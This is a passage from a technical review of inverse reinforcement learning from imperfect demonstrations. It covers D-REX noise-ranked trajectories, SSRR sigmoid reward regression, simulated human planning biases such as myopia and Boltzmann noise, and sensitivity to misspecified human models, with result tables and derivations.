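Suppose the clone acts optimally with probability 0.8 and epsilon is 0.25. Then $p=1-0.8\times0.75=0.4$, so a run of 1,000 steps contains about 400 errors, compared with 200 without added noise. With only four actions, the exact formula gives about 338, because a random draw picks the optimal action a quarter of the time.

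The same arithmetic explains why D-REX discards pairs of noisy runs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, a step that Brown and colleagues report stabilised reward learning. For the robots, the reward network compared excerpts of at most 50 steps. With $b$ at 0.8, a 50-step excerpt contains 10 errors on average without noise and 12 with epsilon at 0.05, so the noisier excerpt will by chance have fewer errors more than a quarter of the time. With epsilon at 0.3, the average rises to 22, and the order reverses in well under 1 per cent of cases.

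### What a person with habits would change

The derivation makes three simplifying assumptions: each state has only one best action, the states in a run are independent of one another, and $b$ is the same in every state. Whether the first holds depends on the task, not the demonstrator. The second fails in most tasks for both people and programs, because each action affects which state comes next. A person with habits would break the third most clearly.

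A person might act correctly in 800 of 1,000 steps and always make the same wrong move in the other 200, which all involve one kind of situation. A faithful clone would do the same. Its average $b$ is still 0.8, and the formula for the total still holds as long as the noise does not change how often each situation comes up. With epsilon at 0.25, the expected total is still about 400 errors.

Noise replaces the habitual move in a quarter of those 200 steps, so the move appears about 150 times. The cleaner runs, which D-REX ranks higher, contain more of the bad habit than the noisier ones. If the habit's effects are visible in the recorded states, training on this ranking pushes the network to reward it. Noise adds more occasional slips, however, so the network learns to penalise their results. D-REX should therefore be better at removing a person's random slips than their habits.

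Where the habit occurs, $b$ is zero and noise can only lower the error rate. More generally, under the exact formula, adding noise raises the error rate only if $b$ is greater than $1/|A|$, the chance of picking the best action at random. A habit can therefore make the assumption false in one situation while noise still makes the run as a whole worse.

Checkpoints also have habits, so this problem is not unique to people. D-REX's tests with checkpoints show that it can perform well despite whatever habits those agents had, but not that it would perform as well with a person's habits.

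### Compounding errors

Brown and colleagues treat compounding errors separately, using an earlier result for behavioural cloning. If a run has $T$ steps and each step can lose at most one unit of reward, the loss compared with an optimal policy satisfies

$$\text{loss}\le T^2\bigl(1-b(1-\epsilon)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side of the bound grows with epsilon, and the D-REX paper takes this as proof that the gap from the expert grows too. But an upper bound can rise without the loss itself rising. This bound is also too loose to be useful here. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives it as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2p$, since a run of $T$ steps cannot lose more than $T$. With 1,000 steps and $p=0.2$, $T^2p$ is 200,000, but the run can lose at most 1,000.

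The informal argument behind the bound is more useful, because it shows how much the damage from noise depends on the task. If one error ruins the rest of the run, a clone with a 0.2 chance of error at each step completes four good steps on average before its first mistake, and one with a 0.4 chance completes 1.5. Both lose nearly all of the 1,000 steps. If errors did not compound, they would complete 800 and 600 good steps on average.

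The same noise schedule can lower performance gradually on one task and abruptly on another. When a single error is fatal, a clone with a 0.001 chance of error per step completes about 632 of 1,000 steps on average. Setting epsilon to 0.05 reduces that to about 19.

Brown and colleagues checked the assumption directly by running noisy clones on two robot tasks and seven Atari games and plotting their true scores. As noise increased, average performance fell nearly monotonically until it matched random play. The clones copied partly trained agents, so this is evidence about noise added to copies of checkpoints.

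### Scores on robots and Atari

Agents trained on D-REX's rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. Brown and colleagues also trained Atari agents on a constant reward of 1 per step to see how much of the result came from staying alive.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | not tested |
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not tested |
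| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

HalfCheetah is the clearest success. The only demonstration scored 188 and the policy cloned from it scored −116, but the final agent reached 973. That score still left a lot of room for improvement. On a newer version of the task, the early SAC checkpoint that Pan and colleagues later used as their "suboptimal" policy scored about 4,030, and their fully trained agent scored about 15,950.

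The Hopper result varied widely, with a mean of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574. GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, scored higher on Hopper, at 2,700. As in the T-REX tests, each score is the best of three training runs.

In Pong, the demonstrations won by 3.7 points on average, but the D-REX agent trained from them lost by an average of 9.5 points, and by 21 in its worst game. The clone, which used no reward learning, won by an average of 8.6. The high Q\*bert score is again weak evidence that the agent had learned the goal, because it came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

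D-REX's successes in Beam Rider and Breakout are also less impressive because, as in Q\*bert, an agent trained on the constant reward beat the best demonstration just by learning to survive. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX because a player can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, and agents trained on the constant reward scored 0 and 1.

### Demonstrations of doing nothing

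Noise alone did not give a usable ranking in Atari. Brown and colleagues had to add four 500-step runs in which the player did nothing, ranked below everything else. Without these runs, the learned reward function often gave a small positive reward for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen, accumulating this reward almost indefinitely.

The researchers acknowledge that the extra runs give the method some knowledge about the task. They added another hint when selecting Atari excerpts by ensuring that the less noisy excerpt began no earlier in the game than the noisier one. This encourages a reward for progress as well as steady play.

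The assumption that inactivity is bad could cause problems with human demonstrators. Someone steering a robot may pause to plan the next move, and a reward function trained to score inactivity low might penalise the pause even if it improved the next action. In some risky tasks, waiting is the best action. Brown and colleagues leave those tasks to future work.

Atari clones also needed a little noise to work properly. In Breakout, the player has to launch a new ball after losing one, and a clone with no randomness may never press the button. A small amount of noise can make it do so, which is why the Atari schedule's lowest level is 0.02 and not zero. The Atari curves that Brown and colleagues offer as evidence that noise lowers performance start at 0.01, so they omit the levels below that, where adding noise could raise performance.

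### A curve instead of a ladder

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, accept that noise lowers performance but object to using only the order of the noise levels. They added noise to fully trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks and measured the true score at each level. The scores typically followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

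$$\sigma(\epsilon)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\epsilon-x_0)}}+y_0.$$

Here $x_0$ is the noise level halfway through the drop, $k$ controls how abrupt the drop is, $c$ sets its size and $y_0$ shifts the curve up or down. All four vary with the task and the agent.

The sigmoid had an average $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 means a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 for the fall in equal steps that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the sigmoid, especially in Atari, where they fitted four parameters to only five noise levels. The robot curves are stronger evidence because they have 20 levels.

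To explain where the even spacing comes from, Chen and colleagues consider three runs with increasing noise. Let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the total rewards that the network assigns to them. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ are fixed, the part of the ranking loss that depends on the middle run is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{-(r_2-r_3)}\right).$$

This is smallest when the two gaps are equal, so that

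$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}.$$

The ranks reflect only the order of the noise levels, so runs with 0, 1 and 100 per cent noise get the same spacing as runs with 0, 50 and 100 per cent, although a run with 1 per cent noise may be almost as good as a clean one.

The example shows a real weakness in the loss, but it overstates the effect on D-REX as Brown and colleagues ran it. In their robot experiments, they discarded pairs with similar noise levels, so they would never have compared a run with 1 per cent noise to a clean one. In their Atari experiments, the noise levels were almost evenly spaced. The proof also assumes that the middle run's total can take any value, whereas a real network has to apply one reward function to every state in every run.

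Chen and colleagues' own method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), tries to learn the spacing. It starts with adversarial IRL, or AIRL, which trains a reward network to distinguish the demonstrations from a policy's behaviour while the policy tries to earn that reward. SSRR then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with AIRL's reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward to match the curve. If $\hat J(\tau_i)$ is the total reward that the new network gives to run $i$, the loss is

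$$\mathcal L_{\text{SSRR}}=\mathbb E_i\left[\left(\hat J(\tau_i)-\sigma(\epsilon_i)\right)^2\right].$$

The curve can smooth out irregular scores from the first reward, but it still depends on that reward, which AIRL learned from flawed demonstrations. If the first reward gives a demonstrator's habit a high score, fitting a sigmoid will not remove that bias.

### Which correlations belong to D-REX

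Chen and colleagues compared how well learned rewards correlated with the true rewards on three robot tasks. Their paper gives two sets of correlations for D-REX. The introduction gives 0.854 for HalfCheetah, 0.797 for Hopper and 0.621 for Ant, while the results section gives 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621 for the same tasks.

Their full table supports the second set. D-REX as published gets its noisy runs from a behavioural clone, which gave a correlation of −0.023 on Hopper. The introduction's 0.797 comes from a variant that ran D-REX on noisy runs from AIRL's policy, and 0.854 looks like a misprint of 0.845. The difference matters because the abstract credits earlier work with a correlation of about 0.75, which matches the average of the introduction's figures, while the average for D-REX as published is 0.48.

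| Task | Source of noisy runs | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Clone | 0.845 | 0.883 |
| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | Clone | −0.023 | −0.050 |
| Hopper | AIRL | 0.797 | 0.813 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | Clone | 0.621 | 0.649 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.335 | 0.615 |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.199 | 0.970 |

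Noisy-AIRL is a version of AIRL that is also trained on noisy behaviour. In the table, the source of the noisy runs often matters more than the choice between a ranking and a curve. On Hopper, both methods failed with runs from a clone but did well with runs from AIRL or Noisy-AIRL. When the two methods used the same runs, their correlations differed by less than 0.1, except on Ant with runs from AIRL or Noisy-AIRL, where SSRR had a much higher correlation.

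Chen and colleagues also changed Hopper and Ant so that a run continued after the robot fell over. Normally the run ends there, so the return depends almost entirely on how long the run lasts, and even a constant reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true one. Some of D-REX's apparent success on the usual Hopper task may therefore come from run length.

The gap between SSRR and D-REX was larger in the trained agents' scores than in most of the correlations. SSRR's agents scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, while D-REX's scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. All six beat the best demonstrations, which scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For each method and task, the researchers trained the agent on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice that requires knowing the true reward. The demonstrators were again partly trained agents,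 this time trained with SAC.

### Table tennis with human-taught strokes

The same paper includes a small test with human demonstrations. A person guided a robot arm by hand through five topspin strokes, in which the racket brushes up the back of the ball so that it dips after crossing the net. The strokes were imperfect because they only narrowly cleared the net and could have had more speed and spin.

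Epsilon-greedy noise would have sent the arm random speed commands, so Chen and colleagues instead added smoother Gaussian disturbances to the joint speed commands, from none at the lowest noise level to eight at the highest. Performance fell clearly between those two levels. This supports the idea that noise makes a human-taught skill worse, at least for one stroke and one type of noise.

The robot trained with SSRR returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations did, and 75 per cent of its strokes succeeded, compared with 20 per cent for AIRL. The abstract also reports 40 per cent more topspin, but Chen and colleagues measure topspin by downward acceleration, which rose by 14 per cent in the detailed results. That acceleration includes gravity, so spin alone could have risen by more, but the only 40 per cent rise in the results is in the reward that SSRR learned.

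The speed and spin figures cover only ten successful strokes, not misses. The test did not include D-REX, so it provides no evidence that a curve works better than a ranking for human demonstrations. It does show that a method built on added noise can improve on strokes taught by a person, without needing the noisy strokes to resemble a weaker player's.

### When noise might not make things worse

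*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tested D-REX and SSRR on a more varied set of demonstrators. For two simulated robots, the demonstrations came in equal shares from four partly trained copies of an agent and one fully trained copy. The worst demonstrations were worse than random behaviour. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the poor demonstrators spun around the centre without reaching the target.

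D-REX and SSRR both did poorly on this data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding noise may improve a demonstration that is already worse than random, which would put the runs in the wrong order. This is plausible, but they don't report how often it happened. Their own method was also given correct rankings for 5 per cent of the demonstrations, which D-REX and SSRR did not need. T-REX had the same rankings and still did worse than their method, so incorrect ranks may not be the whole explanation.

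D-REX explicitly assumes that demonstrators perform better than random, but human beginners may not always do so. In Brown and colleagues' test of T-REX with human demonstrators, even the best novice game of Video Pinball scored far below the random play that Kurin and colleagues measured. If the two scores are comparable, adding noise to a clone of those novices would probably improve its play, and D-REX would learn from a reversed ranking.

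Pan and colleagues raised the broader objection that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. They did not test this, and their experiments did not include D-REX. Chen and colleagues' curves are evidence against the objection in ten fairly standard tasks, because the scores closely fit a sigmoid that falls steadily as noise increases. But those curves describe fully trained agents. The Breakout clones that needed noise to launch the ball are a small exception to the steady decline.

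Pan and colleagues used the mixtures of two SAC checkpoints described earlier as their demonstrators. They included no people and no graded levels of noise, so their data cannot show whether performance falls steadily as noise increases.

### Noise as a training signal and as a model of a person

D-REX uses noise to produce bad examples. The noisy runs need to be worse than the clean ones in ways that reveal the goal, but they don't need to resemble human behavior. Other researchers use noise to represent an imperfect person, which assumes that people make the kinds of mistakes noise produces. D-REX's results support using noise to produce bad examples, but they provide almost no evidence that noise resembles human error.

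Later work has kept the first use but limited the damage the noise can do. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) ranks noisy versions of a robot's route but keeps epsilon between 0 and 0.2 so that the runs keep some of the demonstration's shape. *PROF* (2025), which uses noisy runs to choose between candidate reward functions, leaves the last step of each run unchanged because a random change there could turn a failure into a success and make the label wrong.

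Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, use D-REX only to produce a rough initial reward. They run the noisy clones in a learned simulation, so that a real robot doesn't have to make dangerous random movements, and then refine the reward by asking which of two runs is better. In a simple maze, the success rate after 18 training runs was 100 per cent with two demonstrations, compared with 0 without any. After 30 runs, the method also reached 100 per cent without demonstrations. With images of the maze as input, ten demonstrations raised the success rate from 25 to 69 per cent.

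A bad ranking does less harm in this arrangement, because later answers can correct it. But the experiments probably make the correction look easier than it would be with people, because a program answered the questions and never made a mistake.

ILEED, which estimates each demonstrator's skill, relies on the second use. As Pan and colleagues describe it, ILEED treats every demonstrator as a mixture of an optimal policy and uniformly random actions, in proportions that depend on skill and situation. They object that someone may consistently struggle with one skill without acting randomly overall. Letting skill vary with the situation can capture where such a person fails, but uniform noise cannot capture the specific mistake they make.

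Human demonstrations also have faults that added noise cannot produce. Chen and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis by Kaiser and colleagues that lists five faults: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, actions without a reason, demonstrations that cover too few situations, and a mistaken idea of the goal. Random actions can imitate the first three to some extent, but they do not make a demonstrator pursue the wrong goal, and they tend to widen the range of situations covered rather than narrow it.

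On Pan and colleagues' mixed checkpoint data for Ant, ILEED scored 1,428 and their own method scored 6,085. This is weak evidence about how well either would learn from human demonstrators. Their method could practise in the simulator, but ILEED could not, and neither could plain behavioural cloning, which scored 1,342. The data also came from a mixture of one good and one bad policy, as their method assumes, so the test favoured their model of imperfection over ILEED's.

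## Temperature sweeps and simulated planning biases in small decision problems

Noise and early stopping make a demonstrator worse but give the experimenter little control over how it plans. Small decision problems allow more control. In a grid world, where the demonstrator moves one square at a time, a computer can calculate the value of every action exactly. Researchers can then build a planner with a chosen flaw and compare the reward a learner infers from its behavior with the true reward. These experiments are the clearest evidence of what happens when a learner is wrong about the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes, though nearly all the demonstrators in them are programs.

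### Making a Boltzmann demonstrator

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a typical recipe. The researchers generated 100 grids of 8 by 8 squares, gave each square a random reward, and found the action values by value iteration. This procedure starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeats the update

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

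until the numbers settle. Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and the discount $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The sum for each action is then its value, $Q(s,a)$. The softmax rule turns these values into choice probabilities, and the program samples moves from them. Each grid supplied five demonstrations of at most five moves, with beta set to 2.

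In a sweep, the experimenter generates demonstrations at several betas and runs IRL on each set. If one of five actions is worth 1 more than each of the other four, the demonstrator picks it 20 per cent of the time at beta 0, 65 per cent at beta 2 and 97 per cent at beta 5. Experimenters commonly score the inferred reward by planning with it and measuring how much true reward the plan earns.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to know the value of every action exactly. This makes it an odd model of a novice, because it never misjudges a situation and only its final choice is unreliable.

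### Tests with the right model built in

In the main grid tests of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner used the same beta as the demonstrator. Its prior, the reward distribution it assumed before receiving any data, was also the one from which the researchers drew the true rewards. Under these conditions, the 90 per cent ranges from exact Bayesian inference should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. The new method's ranges did so 90.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for an older approximation.

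This is a good way to check how closely an algorithm approximates the Bayesian answer, which was the purpose. The test can't show whether that answer would be right for a person, because the demonstrator's mistakes came from the same formula the learner used to interpret them.

The researchers also tried mismatched betas. They chose four values, from random to optimal behaviour, and trained the learner with every combination of true and assumed beta. They then measured how much probability it gave to the best action. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a more random demonstrator than the real one. With more data the correct beta mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate.

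Even so, a wrong beta is a mild error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that doubling every reward changes Boltzmann choices exactly as doubling beta does. A learner that assumes half the true beta will therefore tend to infer a reward twice as large, which still ranks all policies correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the ranking stays correct for any wrong temperature in the Boltzmann model. The proof assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't rule out the losses seen with a few short demonstrations. But a temperature sweep mostly varies the demonstrator in the one respect that a Boltzmann-assuming learner can compensate for by rescaling the reward.

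### Changing the planning equation

Chan and colleagues made more varied demonstrators by altering the value iteration update itself.

| Simulated bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The planner raises outcome probabilities to a power $n$ and rescales them |
| Optimism or pessimism | The planner inflates the probability of good or bad outcomes |
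| Prospect bias | A logarithm flattens large gains and losses, and losses get their own weight |
| Extremal | The planner gives weight to the best single moment, not just the total |
| Myopic discount | The planner uses a lower $\gamma$ |
| Myopic horizon | The planner stops after $h$ updates |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The planner discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

They tested these planners on 20 random problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner calculated the exact probability of each reward from a recording of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

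When the learner knew the exact bias, every type except prospect bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational demonstrator did. With 30 steps, optimism was the most informative, followed by illusion of control with $n$ at 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with beta at 10. Despite the label, a planner with $n$ below 1 underestimates its control. These were the best settings from each sweep, and many other settings made inference worse.

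A two-action problem from the same paper shows how mistakes can help a learner. One action gives a positive reward $\theta$, and the other gives nothing. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, which reveals nothing about the size of $\theta$. A Boltzmann demonstrator with beta 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if $\theta$ is 1 and 95 per cent if $\theta$ is 3, so a long enough recording reveals the value. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator would not help, because it errs equally often whatever $\theta$ is. Mistakes add information only when the error rate depends on the stakes in a way the learner knows. If human error rates depend less on the stakes, tests with Boltzmann demonstrators will overstate how much a learner can infer from human mistakes.

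Short-sighted planning can reveal a demonstrator's reward too. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who wanted to merge into another lane and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. With the two shorter horizons, a driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. With the longest horizon, they all merged. Guessing among the four possible rewards gives a log loss of 1.386. A learner that knew the horizon reduced this to 0.690 at horizon 3, but only to 1.383 at horizon 7.

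### What a wrong assumption costs

Those gains depend on the learner modeling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann noise with beta 10 instead, inference became so poor that in some cases ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior would have worked better.

An example with three states shows how this can happen. A demonstrator starts in a hallway, where it can take a coin worth 2 and end the run, or walk into a room for no immediate reward. In the room it can open a box worth 3 or leave with nothing, and either choice leads to the third state, the end of the run. Rewards are not discounted, and the learner knows everything except the value of the box, which can't be negative.

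A myopic demonstrator that looks one step ahead compares 2 with 0 and always takes the coin, so its return is 2 out of a possible 3.

Now take a Boltzmann demonstrator with a beta of $(\ln 2)/3$, or about 0.231, which allows for its own later noise. In the room, it opens the box with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3\beta}}=\frac23,$$

so entering the room is worth $\tfrac23\times3=2$ on average. The coin is also worth 2, so it chooses each half the time, and its average return is 2 as well.

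Give both sets of runs to a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with this beta. The Boltzmann demonstrator enters the room in half its runs and opens the box in two thirds of those, and only a box worth 3 fits both figures. For the myopic demonstrator, the learner has to explain why it took the coin every time. If the box is worth $x$, the model gives

$$P(\text{coin}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(V(x)-2)}},\qquad V(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\beta x}}.$$

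This probability is highest at $x=0$, where it is 0.614, compared with 0.5 at the true value of 3. The learner therefore concludes that the box is worthless. After 12 runs, the evidence favours a worthless box over the true value by about 12 to 1, and after 40 runs by about 3,600 to 1. Letting the learner estimate beta as well doesn't correct the error. The learner raises beta and concludes that the box is worth less than the coin.

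A learner that correctly modeled the demonstrator as looking only one step ahead would keep its prior about the box, because the demonstrator never considered it. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator treats the same runs as strong evidence against the box, although they contain no evidence about it, and the matching returns do not reveal this error.

Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong setting still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing the two kinds of myopia did less harm than ignoring myopia altogether.

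### Learning the bias from data

If the experimenter doesn't know the demonstrator's bias, the learner might be able to infer it, but only with further assumptions, because any behaviour can come from an unusual reward pursued well or an ordinary one pursued badly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two ways around this problem in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One method first learned from demonstrations with known rewards. The other initially assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, then adjusted its model.

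The simulated demonstrators were an optimal planner and five biased ones: a myopic planner, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two hyperbolic discounters. The naive discounter doesn't predict that a small reward on the way will divert it, while the sophisticated one takes a detour to avoid that reward. Each planner also had a noisy Boltzmann version, for a total of 12. The tests used random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded squares, and 8,000 demonstrated policies for each learner.

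The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward. Each of the first two columns averages the paper's figures over six demonstrators.

| Learner | Without noise | With Boltzmann noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns the bias, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
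| Learns the bias, no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no model of the bias | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the bias beat the Boltzmann assumption by about 10 points with known rewards and 7 without. But for demonstrators without noise, learning the bias did no better than assuming they were optimal. The first four learners all relied on a neural network that plans only approximately, and that approximation lowered performance more than the biases did. An exact planner that ignored the biases earned 95.8 per cent.

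In these grids, overlooking a systematic bias did little harm compared with the severe harm from overlooking noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still reached the best square, and that an agent can earn nearly all the available reward by going there and staying. Their measure is also more forgiving than log loss, which penalises any confident mistake about the reward, even one that would never affect a plan.

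The gains would probably be smaller with people, because few human demonstrators would supply thousands of complete policies that all share the same bias. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that testing only in simulation is a core limitation.

For the optimal demonstrator, the paper's text wrongly gives the score of the method without known rewards as 86.2 per cent. In the full results, that score belongs to a variant that alternates between training the planner and the reward, and the method as described scored 88.5 per cent.

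### Small errors in the human model

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one reassuring one. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

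In any problem with continuous actions, a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a demonstrator who overvalues tiny ranges of actions around exactly those in the dataset. A person's biases are unlikely to line up with the data like that, so the result is more a limit on what can be guaranteed than a prediction of what will happen in practice.

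The reassuring result requires the choice probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb E_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right],$$

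where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. The average on the right covers only states the person visits, so a model can be wrong elsewhere without loosening the bound. The condition can fail in simple tasks, however. Hong and colleagues give a 3 by 3 grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

For a myopic demonstrator, they also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the gap between the true and assumed discounts. The constant can be large, and with five actions, rewards of at most 3, an assumed discount of 0.98 and a true one of 0.9, the upper bound on the divergence is 1,200. The bound guarantees that the error vanishes as the discounts converge, but it gives little information about the error's size before then.

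Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between rewards. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 puts it far from the original without changing the best behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They also point out that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. From their own analysis, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward.

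The disagreement is sharpest over myopia. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. This is because a learner can add a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it without changing the behaviour it predicts. The two cancel only under the discount factor the learner assumes, so under a different one the altered reward can favour different behaviour. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by estimating a single number, such as the reward at the goal, and keeping everything else fixed. Their result is somewhat reassuring when a researcher already knows most of the reward, but much less so when the whole reward is unknown.

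### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on simulated biases in grids and in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. One set of demonstrators consisted of agents with different amounts of training, much like checkpoints. In each case, when the divergence was small, the reward error was also small.

They then collected games from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Uniform noise would not produce this systematic, situation-dependent error. The researchers pooled the games and trained one policy by behavioural cloning to stand for the human demonstrator. To infer the pad's position, the learner modelled the demonstrator as following the cloned policy with probability $\alpha$ and a near-optimal policy otherwise. The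 error in the inferred position fell as $\alpha$ rose.

This is limited evidence about people. The demonstrator was a clone of ten people averaged together, so it lost their individual habits and any influence of earlier events that the game state doesn't record. The learner's models also improved by mixing in more of the right answer, until at $\alpha=1$ the model was the demonstrator itself. A researcher refining a theory of human error doesn't have the right answer to mix in, and a more detailed theory can still be wrong about the mistake that matters.

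### Invented biases and recorded behaviour

A defender of Boltzmann noise could reply that simulated biases are invented too. Chan and colleagues drew on psychology, but they built their planners by editing terms in an equation, not by fitting recorded behaviour. A planner that always looks exactly three steps ahead may be no more humanlike than a noisy one.

This is a fair objection to using the biases as descriptions of people. The finding that a wrong model can ruin inference still holds, because it requires only that human errors differ from the assumed ones in some way that matters. But these experiments can't show how large the damage would be with people, or which bias a learner should assume.

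Some later proposals use more flexible models of human error. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, suggested letting beta vary by state, but reported only a limited grid-world check and did not run the planned experiments. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to people's comparisons of model outputs, changing beta to give less weight to judgements that are probably biased. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead models which parts of a scene a person attends to, and finds that standard IRL can fail to capture the behaviour of a planner with limited attention.

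Recorded human behaviour gives some support to myopia, though not in its simplest form. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The researchers trained several policies on one shared reward. Each policy added up that reward over a different number of steps and used a learned estimate for everything later. Another network set the weight of each policy in each state.

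| Model | Actions predicted, road crossing | Actions predicted, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, full horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting the planning depth improved predictions on new episodes, and letting the depth vary by state improved them further. Behavioural cloning still predicted actions best, so the planning model missed some regularities in how people acted. Better prediction also doesn't show that the inferred reward was more accurate, because the participants' true rewards are unknown. The new rewards correlated with those from standard AIRL at about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task.

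Planning depth also changed in opposite directions on the two tasks. Near a vehicle, the model gave more weight to shorter planning for pedestrians and to longer planning for drivers, although the size of the drivers' shift varied a lot between training runs. A simulated demonstrator with one fixed planning horizon would reproduce neither shift.

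## The Overcooked game: noisy players and training checkpoints tested against people

An observer can study a lone demonstrator's mistakes afterwards, but a partner has to cope with mistakes as they happen. Researchers often study this with a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. It is one of the few tasks on which they have tested Boltzmann planners, training checkpoints and real people.

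The results seem to conflict. A Boltzmann planner was very poor at predicting how people played, yet agents that practised with training checkpoints worked well with people.

### Two cooks, five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the simplified Overcooked game and recorded people playing it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

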